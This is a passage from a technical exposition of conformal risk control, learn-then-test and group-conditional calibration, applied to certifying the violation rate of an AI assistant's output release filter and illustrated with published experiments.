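We can score a released violation as 1, a released acceptable output as 0, and any withheld output as α. If the system releases at least one output, the average score is at most α exactly when the selective error rate is at most α. We call this score the *linearised selective loss*.

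In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) use the same loss with α subtracted from every score, and explain why it is not monotone. Before the subtraction, withholding a wrong answer lowers the loss from 1 to α, but withholding a correct answer raises it from 0 to α.

### How badly conformal risk control can fail

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a counterexample in which conformal risk control misses its target by almost as much as possible. At each of N settings besides the fallback, every example has a loss of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of its loss at every other setting. At the fallback, the loss is always 0.

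With the running example's numbers, suppose p is 2%, so every setting except the fallback has twice the target risk. The rule accepts a setting if at most nine of the 999 calibration losses are 1, and any one setting passes by chance in about 0.47% of draws. With 1,000 settings, at least one passes in over 99% of draws, and the rule picks it. That setting still has a 2% chance of a loss on the next output, so the expected loss is 1.98%.

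In general, the expected loss is p times the probability that at least one setting passes calibration by chance. Raising p lowers that probability, but adding enough settings offsets the drop, so the expected loss can get arbitrarily close to 1, or to B if the losses are scaled up.

The extreme cases are very artificial. With 999 examples and p at 50%, the counterexample would need more than 10²⁷⁹ settings. Thresholds on a single detector are also far from independent. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on how the sample size compares with the logarithm of the number of settings. With 100 settings instead of 1,000 and p still at 2%, the expected loss is only 0.76%, because in 62% of draws no setting passes and the company uses the fallback.

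### Using the worst loss at any stricter setting

One remedy, also from Angelopoulos and colleagues, is to replace the loss with

L̃(λ) = the largest value of L(λ′) over all λ′ ≥ λ

The new loss is monotone by construction, so conformal risk control applies to it. The original loss never exceeds the new one, so it meets the target too.

The replacement works well if the original loss rises only slightly. Suppose the company scores a released violation as 1 and a withheld acceptable output as 0.001, to reflect the inconvenience. After the replacement, every acceptable output has a loss of 0.001 at every setting, which takes up at most a tenth of the 1% target.

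Replacing each loss with its maximum over all stricter settings does not work for the selective error rate. A withheld output has a linearised loss of α, and the fallback setting withholds everything, so after the replacement every output has a loss of at least α at every setting. The average calibration loss is then already at least α, and adding B for the unseen example pushes the bound above the target, so no setting can pass, however good the detector is.

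Aldirawi and colleagues tested a case between these extremes, an object detector for MS COCO photographs. Their loss weighted the share of objects missed at 65% and a penalty for listing more than three objects at 35%. They set the target risk at 33% and used 2,500 calibration images and 3,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal risk control had an average risk close to the target and listed 5.1 objects per image. The worst-value version listed 12.6, and its measured risk exceeded the target in about 2% of splits.

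A milder version takes the worst value of the average loss rather than of each example's loss, so a setting passes only if the observed average meets the target there and at every stricter setting. This blocks the counterexample because one lucky setting is no longer enough. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove only that the risk meets the target in the limit of large samples, and do not know whether it does at a fixed sample size. One confident mistake can also rule out every looser setting. Among the six outputs above, with a 30% target, the violation scored 0.2 would limit the system to releasing one output.

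Lin and Dong use this version to decide when a language model should answer a question. With a 15% target, the average error rate among accepted answers was 14.3% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. The models answered 46.2% of the CoQA questions and 58.7% of the MedMCQA questions, about 6 and 7 percentage points more than with a method that used Hoeffding's bound. Part of that gain comes from the weaker guarantee, and part probably comes from avoiding Hoeffding's bound, which is loose for yes/no errors.

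### Learn-then-test on the released outputs

Learn-then-test does not need a monotone loss. For the selective error rate, the company computes each setting's p-value from the outputs that the setting releases. If it releases r of the calibration outputs and k of those are violations, then

p = P(Binom(r, α) ≤ k)

With a 1% target and δ = 5%, a setting that releases 900 of the 999 outputs passes if at most three of the 900 are violations, whether it is tested alone or in a fixed sequence. A setting that releases fewer than 299 outputs cannot pass, even with no violations. A fixed sequence that started at the fallback would therefore stop immediately, so the company should start at a setting that it expects, from other data, to release several hundred outputs.

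Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, with 5,000 calibration images and 45,000 test images. The classifier named a class only if its highest predicted probability was above a threshold. They tried 1,001 thresholds, with a target error rate of 15% and δ = 10%, and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits. They dropped any threshold at which the classifier answered on fewer than 25 calibration images. Without a minimum like this, the strictest thresholds would have stopped fixed-sequence testing immediately, because a threshold needs at least 15 answers to pass, even if all of them are correct.

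To pass the test, a threshold needs an observed error rate below the target. If the classifier answers 4,000 of the 5,000 images at some threshold, that threshold passes a fixed-sequence test with an observed error rate of up to about 14.3%, compared with about 12.9% under Bonferroni.

The same approach can handle errors that vary in size. Angelopoulos and colleagues also used one model to predict households' medical spending and a second to estimate how far off each prediction would be. The system gave a prediction only when the estimated error was small, and they controlled the mean squared error of the predictions it gave.

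### Calibration rules that barely change when one example is removed

Learn-then-test gives a high-probability guarantee, which is more than some users need. Angelopoulos's *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* targets a guarantee in expectation instead, and replaces the requirement that the loss be monotonic with a condition on the calibration rule.

Let A be the rule that the company runs on its n examples, and let A* be a reference rule that could see all n + 1. Both must ignore the order of the examples. Write D for the full set and D₋ᵢ for the set without example i. The rule A is *β-stable* with respect to A* if

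E[ (1/(n+1)) Σ Lᵢ(A(D₋ᵢ)) ] ≤ E[ (1/(n+1)) Σ Lᵢ(A*(D)) ] + β

where both sums run over all n + 1 examples. On the left, each example gets its loss at a setting chosen without it. On the right, all the examples get their losses at one setting chosen with everything in view. So β limits how much worse the rule does, on average, on an example it has not seen.

The guarantee follows quickly.

1. The examples are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to be the one that came last. The left side therefore equals the expected loss on the next example at the setting the company deploys.
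2. For the same reason, the average on the right equals the expected loss of the last example at the reference setting.
3. If that expected loss is at most α − β, the expected loss on the next example is at most α.

In practice, the company calibrates to α − β instead of α. For monotone losses, ordinary conformal risk control has β = 0. β is large in the counterexample because the chosen setting performs well only on the examples used to choose it.

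For the selective error rate, the rule A picks the loosest setting at which the average linearised loss is at most α. The paper proves that it is β-stable with

β = 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1)

Here K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the sorted list of scores when one example is removed. K is small if the detector ranks outputs well, because the error rate then rises quickly past the target as the threshold loosens. K can be large if the error rate stays near the target across many consecutive scores.

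This bound is too loose for a strict target. In the running example, each place the threshold moves adds about 0.2 percentage points to β. If one in ten outputs near the threshold is a violation, removing a released violation lets the threshold move about 11 places before the error rate returns to 1%. The bound is then about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the 1% target.

Angelopoulos therefore estimates β directly from its definition, using the bootstrap. This means drawing n + 1 examples with replacement from the calibration set, calculating the difference between the two sides, and averaging over many such draws. Two experiments in the paper compare the plain rule, the rule corrected by the estimated β, and learn-then-test with δ = 10%.

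| Task | n | Estimated β | Plain rule | Corrected rule | Learn-then-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective classification, ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.006 | Accuracy just below the 90% target | Just above 90% | Much more cautious, and more variable |
| Share of marked pixels that are not polyp | 500 | About 0.00007 | Met the target closely | Almost identical to the plain rule | More cautious |

The polyp loss is so stable because it changes gradually. Suppose each example's loss changes at a rate of at most L as the setting moves, and the average loss is falling at a rate of at least m where it crosses the target. Then β is at most L/(m(n + 1)) under some further conditions, mainly that the average does not come close to the target at any looser setting.

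Learn-then-test looks worse in these comparisons partly because it gives a high-probability guarantee and the other two rules do not.

A β of 0.006 is small next to a 10% error target, but it is more than half of a 1% target. The linearised loss guarantees only that P(released and violating) is at most α · P(released) + β, so the selective error rate can exceed α by up to β divided by the share of outputs released. If the classifier answers half the images, a β of 0.006 allows an excess of 1.2 percentage points. The paper's selective accuracy bound leaves out this division.

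The larger gap is that the proof covers only the true β. No finite-sample result shows that the bootstrap estimate is large enough, and Angelopoulos leaves that to future work. A bootstrap sample contains many duplicates, so when the calculation removes an example, an identical copy remains about 63% of the time. This could make the rule look more stable than it is and the estimate of β too small.

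### A correction for the number of settings

Aldirawi and colleagues give a correction that the company can calculate without estimating anything. They assume independent draws, a loss between 0 and B, a list of m candidate settings fixed in advance, and a fallback whose true risk is at most α. They prove that ordinary conformal risk control then satisfies

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α + D, where D = B√(log(2m)/2n) + B/(2√(2n·log(2m)))

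The proof shows that the largest gap between the observed and true average loss at any of the m settings is at most D on average. The chosen setting has an observed average loss of at most α, so its true risk exceeds α by no more than this gap.

The excess D is of order √(log m / n), so doubling the number of settings barely changes it, but halving it takes four times as many labels. With m = 100 and n = 999, √(log m / n) is 6.8% and D is 5.6%, so the guarantee for a 1% target is an expected loss of at most 6.6%. The company could try to cancel the excess by calibrating to α − D, but this is negative until it has about 31,700 labels.

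A version that uses the variance gives a smaller excess when errors are rare. If the loss has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 at every setting, roughly that of a yes/no loss with a 1% error rate, the excess falls to about 1.2 points. That excess is still larger than the target, and the company would have to know the largest standard deviation in advance.

Aldirawi and colleagues construct losses for which the excess is at least a constant times √(log m / n), so a sharper analysis of the same rule cannot improve on this order in general. These losses are independent across settings, as in the earlier counterexample. The excess is usually smaller with real thresholds, and if the loss changes gradually with the setting, the bound no longer depends on m.

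The correction is more practical for looser targets. In a simulation with 10,000 calibration examples, 100 settings and a 15% target, D was 1.8 percentage points. The average risk was 14.7% under the plain rule and 12.8% under the corrected rule.

In the MS COCO experiment, the corrected rule exceeded the target in about 1% of splits and listed 8.7 objects per image, compared with 12.6 for the worst-value method. But its guarantee probably did not apply, because calibrating to α − D also requires the fallback's true risk to be at most α − D. That limit was about 29% here, and the fallback's measured risk was about 32%. The linearised selective loss has the same problem, because its value at the fallback is exactly α, which is above α − D.

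### Choosing a remedy

If the loss rises only slightly as the setting tightens, the company should replace the loss at each setting with its highest value at that setting or any stricter one, which keeps the full finite-sample guarantee. For the selective error rate, it should use learn-then-test with exact binomial p-values if it has enough released examples to pass the test. The stability method suits a company that needs only an average guarantee, has a target well above the estimated β, and can accept an estimate instead of a proof. The correction for the number of settings is worth considering only if the target is loose or the company has tens of thousands of labels.

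The company can sometimes avoid the problem by certifying a monotone rate instead, such as released violations as a share of all outputs. If that share is at most 0.9% and the system releases at least 90% of outputs, the selective error rate is at most 1%. Measuring the release rate requires no labels, so the company can measure it precisely on ordinary traffic.

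## What an average guarantee says about a single input

The guarantees described so far are marginal. A company that certifies a 1% rate of released violations therefore does not know whether the violations are spread evenly over its traffic or fall mostly on questions about medication. Someone asking about medication wants to know the rate for questions like theirs, which is a *conditional* rate.

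### Three meanings of "conditional"

Researchers use the word "conditional" for guarantees that solve different problems. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, distinguishes conditioning on the training data, on the input and on the label, and counts eight combinations. Three kinds of guarantee matter for the assistant.

The high-probability guarantee is conditional on the calibration draw because it concerns the one threshold the company deploys, but the risk it limits is still an average over all inputs.

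A guarantee conditional on a group limits the error rate within that group, such as medical questions or outputs in Portuguese, while one conditional on the exact input limits the error rate for one particular output. A calibration sample that happens to be favorable provides neither guarantee. Even with one of them, a person who sends hundreds of messages isn't protected from facing the error rate again with each message.

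*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that, in the original version of conformal prediction, a badly chosen scoring rule can give a 10% average error rate by getting every future prediction wrong in about one in ten draws of the data. Calibrating on separate, independent data prevents this, but does not make error rates even across inputs.

### How concentrated the errors can be

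Suppose a group makes up a share s of all inputs and has risk R_g. Losses are not negative, so the group's contribution to the overall risk, s·R_g, cannot exceed the total. If the overall risk is at most α, then

R_g ≤ the smaller of B and α/s

With a 1% target, a group that makes up 20% of inputs can have an error rate of up to 5%, and a group that makes up 2% can have a rate of up to 50%. The guarantee gives no protection to a group that makes up 1% or less. If the assistant produces a million outputs a day, all 10,000 outputs for a group that makes up 1% could be violations that get released.

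Real error rates are usually less lopsided. Vovk calibrated a spam classifier on 999 messages with a target error rate of 5%, counting an error when the classifier's set of possible labels omitted the true one. Over eight random splits, the average error rate was 5.75% overall, 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. Spam made up about 39% of the messages, so its error rate would have been nearly 15% if all the errors had fallen on spam.

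Even in a simple problem, a prediction method that is right 90% of the time on average can fail on every input in a small group. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, consider two independent, normally distributed quantities, X and Y. The smallest region that contains 90% of the pairs is a circle with a radius of about 2.15. If we use the circle to predict Y from X, the prediction is right about 97% of the time when X is near zero. When X is more than 2.15 from zero, which happens for about 3% of inputs, the circle contains no value of Y, so the prediction is always wrong. A fixed interval for Y would be right 90% of the time at every X.

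### No useful guarantee for an exact input

The strongest requirement is that the error rate be at most α at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Lei and Wasserman prove that a prediction interval can meet this requirement only by being infinitely long, except at inputs that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. Vovk proves a version that also covers classification. At almost every input that has no such probability of recurring, the predicted set of labels must include each label with probability at least 1 − α, so with a 1% target it nearly always includes all of them.

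The classification result applies to a release filter. Releasing an output amounts to giving the label set {acceptable}, and withholding it amounts to giving {acceptable, violating}. The set misses the true label exactly when the filter releases a violation. For almost any given output, the set must therefore include "violating" in at least 99% of calibration draws, so the filter withholds the output in those draws, however good the detector is.

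Vovk's proof, applied to the filter, runs as follows.

1. Suppose the filter releases the outputs in some region in 3% of calibration draws.
2. Choose a part of that region so small that 999 calibration outputs almost never include anything from it. This is possible if no single output has a positive probability.
3. Imagine a second population that is identical except that every output in this small part is a violation. Calibration sets from the two populations almost always look the same, so the filter still releases these outputs in about 3% of draws.
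4. In the second population, each of those releases is an error. The error rate at these inputs is about 3%, which breaks the 1% limit.

Releasing nothing meets the requirement if withheld outputs have a loss of zero. A rule that ignores the detector, releasing everything with probability 1% and nothing otherwise, also meets it, because each output then has at most a 1% chance of being a released violation.

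### Every group above a given share

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) studies a weaker requirement, that the error rate be at most α within every group that makes up at least a share s of inputs (δ in the paper's notation). A doctor might accept poor predictions for a few rare kinds of patient, but not for everyone under 25.

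A trivial way to meet this requirement is to tighten the overall target from α to α·s. Even if every error then fell in one group with a share of s or more, that group's error rate could not exceed α. For a 1% limit in every group that makes up at least 2% of outputs, the company would calibrate to 0.02%. Conformal risk control would need at least 4,999 labelled outputs, and the exact binomial bound with δ = 5% would need 14,978 with no released violations among them.

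Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better. Let L(1 − a) be the shortest average length of prediction intervals with an error rate of at most a, when the distribution of the data is fully known. Any method that meets the group requirement for every distribution has an average length of at least

the minimum over c from 0 to 1 of ((1 − α)/(1 − cα)) · L(1 − cαs)

if inputs never repeat exactly. The number c allows for methods that use an even stricter target and occasionally return an empty set. With α = 1%, the fraction in front is never below 0.99, so such tricks save at most 1% of the length. Every method pays almost the full price of the tightened target, even compared with someone who knows the distribution.

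Their theorem concerns the length of intervals, but a simpler argument gives a similar limit for the filter. Suppose 0.5% of all outputs are released violations. Combining them with any other 1.5% of outputs gives a group that makes up 2% of all outputs and has an error rate of at least 25%. To keep the error rate of every group this size at or below 1%, the company has to reduce released violations to 0.02% of all outputs, which is the tightened target.

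This argument assumes that an output's content determines whether it is a violation. If identical content can receive different labels, the released violations are not a group defined by inputs alone. Barber and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds in that case. When inputs never repeat, no one can tell from a finite sample whether a group was chosen by its labels or by its inputs. Any guarantee that covers all large groups of inputs, for every distribution, must therefore also cover large groups defined by inputs and labels together. If 5% of outputs are violations, the violations are such a group, so the filter may miss at most 1% of them on average.

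Unlike the exact-input requirement, this one can be met without withholding nearly all outputs. If 5% of outputs are violations, meeting the 0.02% target means catching 99.6% of them, and an excellent detector could do that while releasing most acceptable outputs. As s shrinks, the filter has to withhold more acceptable outputs.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs require a guarantee that holds for every distribution, including those in which a tiny region is completely different from its surroundings. Stronger assumptions about the data can remove the problem. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the exact-input result from classical testing theory and contrast it with ordinary linear regression. If the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normal noise with constant variance, the textbook 95% prediction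 interval has exactly 95% coverage at every input.

The proofs also require inputs to be *non-atomic*, meaning that no exact input has a positive probability. If the assistant often gives the same stock reply, the company can calibrate on copies of that reply alone. But a reply that makes up 1% of traffic would appear only about ten times among 999 outputs, far short of the 99 examples that conformal risk control needs. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) studies the range between inputs that repeat and inputs that never do, using the *effective support size*, which is roughly the number of distinct inputs that account for nearly all the probability. A dozen categorical features can have a huge number of combinations, but only a few of them may be common.

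The result of Barber and colleagues also depends on covering all large groups at once, including groups nobody would think to name, such as one made of released violations and arbitrary other outputs. A company that cares about ten languages does not need protection for that group.

### The probability that one output is a violation

Without assumptions, a company also can't reliably report the uncertainty for each output, such as a 1% to 3% chance that a given output is a violation. Barber (2020) shows in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that this is true even if the intervals only have to be right on average over inputs.

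Suppose every output in one population has a 5% chance that a reviewer will label it a violation. In a second population, 5% of outputs are certain to get that label and the rest are certain not to, with no visible pattern. If no output ever repeats, samples from the two populations look identical. A valid interval for a single output's probability of getting the label has to allow for the second population, where that probability is always 0 or 1, so the interval must often include 0 or 1.

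Barber calculates the minimum average width. When every output has the same probability t of being a violation, with t at most one half, the width of a 95% interval is at least

- 1 − 0.05/(2t) if t is above 5%
- t/0.1 if t is 5% or less

The minimum width is 95 percentage points for t = 50%, 50 points for t = 5% and 10 points for t = 1%. More labels do not reduce these widths. The company can still estimate the average violation rate among outputs with similar detector scores, but it cannot certify a probability for any single output from that average without further assumptions.

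### Guarantees between the average and the single input

One approach, from Barber and colleagues, is to choose groups of inputs in advance, calibrate a threshold for each group, and apply to each input the strictest threshold among the groups it belongs to. The guarantee holds for any collection of groups, but the predictions are useful only if the collection is simple enough. They measure the collection's complexity by its VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every subset. For example, the collection of all balls in d dimensions has a VC dimension of d + 1.

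For a somewhat stronger guarantee, which also covers exchangeable data, they prove that no method does better than the trivial one once a version of this dimension reaches 2n + 2. With 999 calibration outputs, balls reach this threshold in 1,999 or more dimensions. Language models often represent text with thousands of numbers, so "all groups of similar outputs" may be too rich a collection if the outputs vary in that many directions. Their positive result needs a dimension well below s·n/log²n, which is only about 0.4 for s = 2% and n = 999. A short list of groups is more realistic, and the simplest method is to calibrate separately for each one.

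Another approach is to assume that similar inputs have similar error rates. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into small cells and calibrate within each. The guarantee for each cell holds without assuming smoothness, and if the distribution is smooth, the error rate at each input approaches the target as the sample grows and the cells shrink. *ReCIRC* instead estimates how risk varies with the input, so its control for each input depends on how accurate those estimates are. Smoothness is harder to justify for text, because a missing "not" or a misplaced decimal point can make safe medical advice dangerous.

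Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, penalise concentration itself. Write r(x) for the error rate at input x under the deployed threshold. The L^k criterion is

(E[r(X)^k])^(1/k) ≤ α

With k = 1, this is the ordinary average guarantee. Larger values of k give more weight to high error rates, and as k goes to infinity the criterion approaches the unattainable requirement that the limit hold at every input. The criterion allows a group with share s an error rate of at most α/s^(1/k), which gives these limits for a 1% target.

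| Group's share of inputs | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 50% | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 4.6% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 32% | 10% |

These limits would be valuable, but Lee and Ren explain that the criterion is hard to achieve beyond k = 1 when each input has only one label. It is also very strict for the filter. If the content determines the label, r(x) is always 0 or 1, so squaring it has no effect, and the k = 2 criterion with a 1% target requires an ordinary error rate of at most 0.01%.

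The criterion therefore applies to neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood has a randomly chosen centre, and its error rate is a weighted average in which nearby inputs count most. With k = 2 and a 1% target, at most about 1% of neighbourhoods can have an error rate of 10% or more, where the proportion is taken over both calibration draws and centres. With k = 1, the limit would be 10%.

The method for k = 2 uses pairs of examples because the probability that two independent examples from the same neighbourhood are both errors is the square of that neighbourhood's error rate. Lee and Ren split the calibration set into pairs, assign each pair a random neighbourhood, and pick the most permissive threshold at which the weighted rate of double errors, plus a correction for the unseen pair, is at most α². In the running example, α² is 0.01%, but the correction with 499 pairs is at least about 0.2%,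 so the company would need about 20,000 labelled outputs before any threshold could pass, and more if the neighbourhoods were narrow.

The method is more practical for loose targets. Lee and Ren tested it with a 20% target and 2,000 calibration examples, in a simulation where the outcome was five times as variable for the top fifth of inputs. With intervals of constant width, ordinary conformal prediction failed to control the error rate for some inputs, probably the noisy ones. The k = 2 method gave wider intervals and lower error rates at most inputs. When a better score adapted the intervals to the noise, the two methods gave similar results, so the k = 2 method added little.

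The k = 2 guarantee also does not identify which neighbourhoods have the high error rates. A company with a duty to a particular group, such as children, still has to calibrate for that group.

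## Calibrating by group and by input features

In *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, Aldirawi and Guo prove that calibrating each group on its own examples works for any groups that do not overlap. If group k has nₖ calibration examples, a target αₖ and a largest possible loss Bₖ, its setting is

λ̂ₖ = the smallest λ for which (the group's total loss at λ + Bₖ) / (nₖ + 1) ≤ αₖ

or the fallback if no λ passes. The guarantee is

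E[loss on the next example | it belongs to group k] ≤ αₖ

Calibrating by group means running conformal risk control once per group, with the same conditions on the loss. The proof still applies because examples within a group are still exchangeable.

If 20% of the assistant's outputs are medical, about 200 of the 999 calibration outputs will be too, and the rule allows one released violation among them. If 2% of outputs are legal advice, the sample includes only about 20, so the company has to withhold all legal advice.

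Setting a separate threshold for each group can make a large difference. Aldirawi and Guo simulated three equally common groups, with losses of up to 4 and a target average loss of 0.5. A single threshold gave an average loss of 0.497 overall but 1.091 in the hardest group. Separate thresholds brought the average loss in all three groups close to 0.5.

### The support barrier

Each group now needs at least B/α − 1 examples, or 99 in the running example. Aldirawi and Guo show that no formula can entirely avoid this *support barrier*.

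Suppose the company has 50 labelled legal outputs, none of them a violation, and its rule then chooses a setting that releases some legal outputs. Now consider 51 legal outputs in random order, exactly one of which is a violation that this setting would release. The violation comes last with probability 1/51. In that case the company sees 50 clean outputs and then releases the violation, so its risk is at least 1/51, or about 2%. Any deterministic rule that keeps the guarantee for every distribution must therefore use the fallback after 50 clean examples. This argument does not rule out methods that also use data from other groups.

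The number of groups grows quickly when a company combines attributes. Ten yes/no attributes, such as whether a message concerns health or whether the user is a minor, split the traffic into 1,024 cells. To get 99 examples in each cell, the company needs 101,376 labelled outputs if they are spread perfectly evenly. If the cells are equally common but the company samples at random, it needs about 146,000 for a 95% chance of reaching 99 in every cell. Real traffic is much less even, and the company would have to sample nearly ten million outputs, on average, to get 99 from a cell that makes up one output in 100,000.

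A high-probability guarantee requires even more data. To be 95% sure that ten groups all meet a 1% target, the company can divide δ equally among them and use the exact binomial bound. It then needs at least 528 outputs per group with no released violations, compared with 299 if there were only one group.

### Overlapping groups

Attributes usually overlap. For example, one output can be medical, in Portuguese and addressed to a minor. The company can avoid the 1,024 cells by guaranteeing a rate for each attribute rather than for each combination. Aldirawi and Guo prove this guarantee for two methods.

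When an input can belong to several groups, one approach is to calibrate each group separately and apply the strictest threshold among the input's groups, as Barber and colleagues do. If the output is a list of labels, the system returns every label in the calibrated list for any of those groups. Combining the results this way never raises the loss, so every group keeps its guarantee.

The other option is to calibrate the complete deployed rule on each group and then apply the strictest of the resulting thresholds to everyone. This is worse for the company's filter, because a recipe in Portuguese would have to pass the threshold for medical advice. It can help when groups depend on the true label and the loss gives partial credit for near misses. Suppose a system lists possible grades of an eye disease, and the loss is the distance from the true grade to the nearest one listed. Separate calibration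 scores each group's list alone and ignores the near misses that other groups' labels will add to the final list, so the final list is longer than necessary.

The table shows the average number of labels listed in four of Aldirawi and Guo's comparisons. For the last column, they first used part of the data to learn how far to shift each group's cutoff.

| Task | Separate calibration, combined | One threshold for everyone | One threshold, learned shifts |
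|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordered labels, groups based on the label (simulated) | 2.87 | Not reported | 2.74 |
| Eight label combinations, groups based on the label (simulated) | 1.58 | 1.31 | 1.16 |
| Eight label combinations, groups based on the input (simulated) | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.69 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 2.32 | 2.52 | 3.57 to 4.99 |

The eye-disease data consisted of 2,428 images graded from 0 to 4, and the target loss was 0.1. Ordinary calibration produced an average loss of 0.208 on severe cases. Combining separate calibrations for four overlapping groups kept the loss in every group below 0.06. Calibrating on each exact grade failed for grade 3 in all 100 runs, because that grade had only about 24 of the 39 examples needed.

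A single threshold for everyone did badly because the severe group determined it. Healthy eyes had an average loss of just 0.002, but their lists were longer. When three quarters of the data was used to learn the shifts, the severe group fell below the support barrier in 98% of runs, and the system listed nearly all five grades for every patient. With separate calibration, only the affected groups used the fallback. Aldirawi and Guo could not verify how the classifier had been trained, so they treat these results as descriptive.

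Splitting the data into cells can also produce longer lists of answers than the error target requires. In a simulation with 100 examples, three yes/no labels and a 10% target, a single threshold missed the true answer 12.1% of the time in a rare group. Combining overlapping groups reduced this to 6.2%, and the lists averaged 4.6 of the eight possible answers. Splitting into eight cells reduced it to 0.5%, but the lists averaged 6.3 answers.

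When groups overlap, the overall error rate can exceed a limit that holds within every group. Suppose two groups each contain 60% of outputs, 20% of outputs are in both, and each group has an error rate of 1%. If no errors fall in the overlap, the errors in each group make up 0.6% of all outputs, so the overall rate is 1.2%. Including "all outputs" as one of the groups extends the guarantee to the overall rate.

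### Thresholds that vary with the input

Instead of assigning a threshold to each group, a company can calculate one from features of the input. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, give a guarantee for thresholds of this kind. In terms of a loss L, it has the form

E[w(X) · (L − α)] ≤ 0

for every non-negative weight function w in a class that the user chooses. If w is always 1, this is the ordinary guarantee. If w is 1 for medical outputs and 0 for the rest, it is a guarantee for medical outputs, and the class can include many overlapping groups. Other weights represent a change in the mix of inputs, such as long conversations becoming three times as common.

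The method builds on quantile regression. With only a constant term, quantile regression estimates the usual conformal threshold, a quantile of the calibration scores. Adding features makes the threshold vary with the input, and at the best fit, the error rate is α when examples are weighted by any one of the features. The regression must include the new example, so the software recalculates the threshold for each input.

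The user also has to choose the class. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that the right class is usually unknown and reports that the method's prediction sets were significantly larger than optimal, partly because the guarantee is stronger.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows overlapping groups that depend on both the input and the label. The paper bounds how far a group's error rate can be from the target after one calibration draw, and the bound is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. With 999 examples and δ = 5%, one term of the bound alone is about 93 percentage points for a group with a 10% share. The bound is therefore useful only for common groups and large samples.

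In *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control*, Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) extend the method of Gibbs and colleagues to any bounded monotone loss and learn the features from data. For images, they train a neural network to predict the threshold each image needs, then use the outputs of its second-to-last layer as features. For tables of data, they train a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and treat each leaf of each tree as a group.

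One test of this method used polyp outlines, with a target of finding 90% of polyp pixels on average. Over 100 random splits, the method found 90.6%, and 45.7% of the pixels it marked were polyp, compared with 39.5% for ordinary conformal risk control. In a similar test on pictures of fires, the share of marked pixels that were fire rose from 36.3% to 40.3%.

Their theorem holds in finite samples, but its bound is α plus a term from the *regularizer*, a penalty that reduces overfitting in the regression. The polyp experiment used 1,024 features and fewer than 798 calibration images, so the fit probably depended heavily on such a penalty. The theorem does not give the size of the extra term.

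### Calibrating a risk budget

*ReCIRC* leaves the calibration step unchanged and changes the quantity being calibrated.

1. On separate labelled data, train a model to predict the expected loss for each input at each setting. For a given input, these predictions form an estimated risk curve.
2. For any budget a, give each input the loosest setting at which its predicted loss is at most a.
3. Run conformal risk control on the calibration set to find the largest budget â that passes.

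An output about medication might then need λ = 0.7 to reach a predicted risk of 1%, while a recipe needs only 0.4.

The finite-sample guarantee keeps the average loss over all inputs at or below α, however poor the predictions are. For a particular input x, the paper proves only that the risk is at most â + ε(x), where â is the calibrated budget, which can exceed α, and ε(x) is the largest amount by which the estimated curve understates the true risk. If the model predicts a 1% risk for medication questions and the true risk is 6%, the overall average can still stay below α because other inputs have low risk.

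Under further assumptions, including accurate estimates and smooth risk curves, the risk at almost every input approaches α as the amount of data grows. This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which concern guarantees that must hold for every distribution. Users can partly check the estimates by plotting each group's measured loss against the budget, but they still have to choose the groups.

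*ReCIRC* reports the following averages over 20 repetitions on real data, with a 10% target. The groups reflect how hard the inputs are to predict. "Adaptive" is the method of Blot and colleagues.

| Task | Worst-group risk: one threshold | Adaptive | ReCIRC | Prediction size: one threshold | Adaptive | ReCIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining polyps (pixels) | 39.4% | 11.5% | 10.9% | 15,538 | 20,258 | 22,455 |
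| Labelling news articles (labels) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 11.4% | 5.0 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Recognising letters (letters listed) | 28.6% | 19.4% | 18.5% | 3.1 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Medical insurance costs (interval width) | 20.2% | 20.6% | 12.8% | 9,199 | 8,459 | 6,559 |
| Superconductor temperatures (interval width) | 14.6% | 13.7% | 13.3% | 28.4 | 26.8 | 24.9 |

For polyps, a single threshold met the overall target but missed 39% of the polyp area in the hardest group. Protecting that group made the marked area 45% larger on average. For letters, every list contains at least one letter, so even the shortest lists keep the error rate on easy images well below 10%. Calibration then raises the budget until the overall rate is near the target, which leaves the hardest group at 18.5%. The superconductor differences are within sampling noise, and the researchers used the true answers to choose those groups.

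### Correcting recidivism scores

Group calibration can also correct predictions that are too high or too low on average. Angelopoulos tests this in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* on COMPAS, a risk score that informs bail decisions in the United States. The data come from Broward County, Florida, and record whether each person reoffended. He divides the 1-to-10 score by 10 and treats the result as a predicted probability.

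The groups are Black, White, Hispanic, male and female, so everyone belongs to two of them. Using 1,000 of the 6,787 records, Angelopoulos fits a least-squares correction for each group and adds the relevant two to each person's prediction. Over 100 random samples, this approximately removed the average bias in all five groups. The estimated stability parameter β was 0.0018, so the conservative version of the method made almost no further change. Unlike the methods of Gibbs and Blot, Angelopoulos's method calculates the corrections once, without needing to see the new input.

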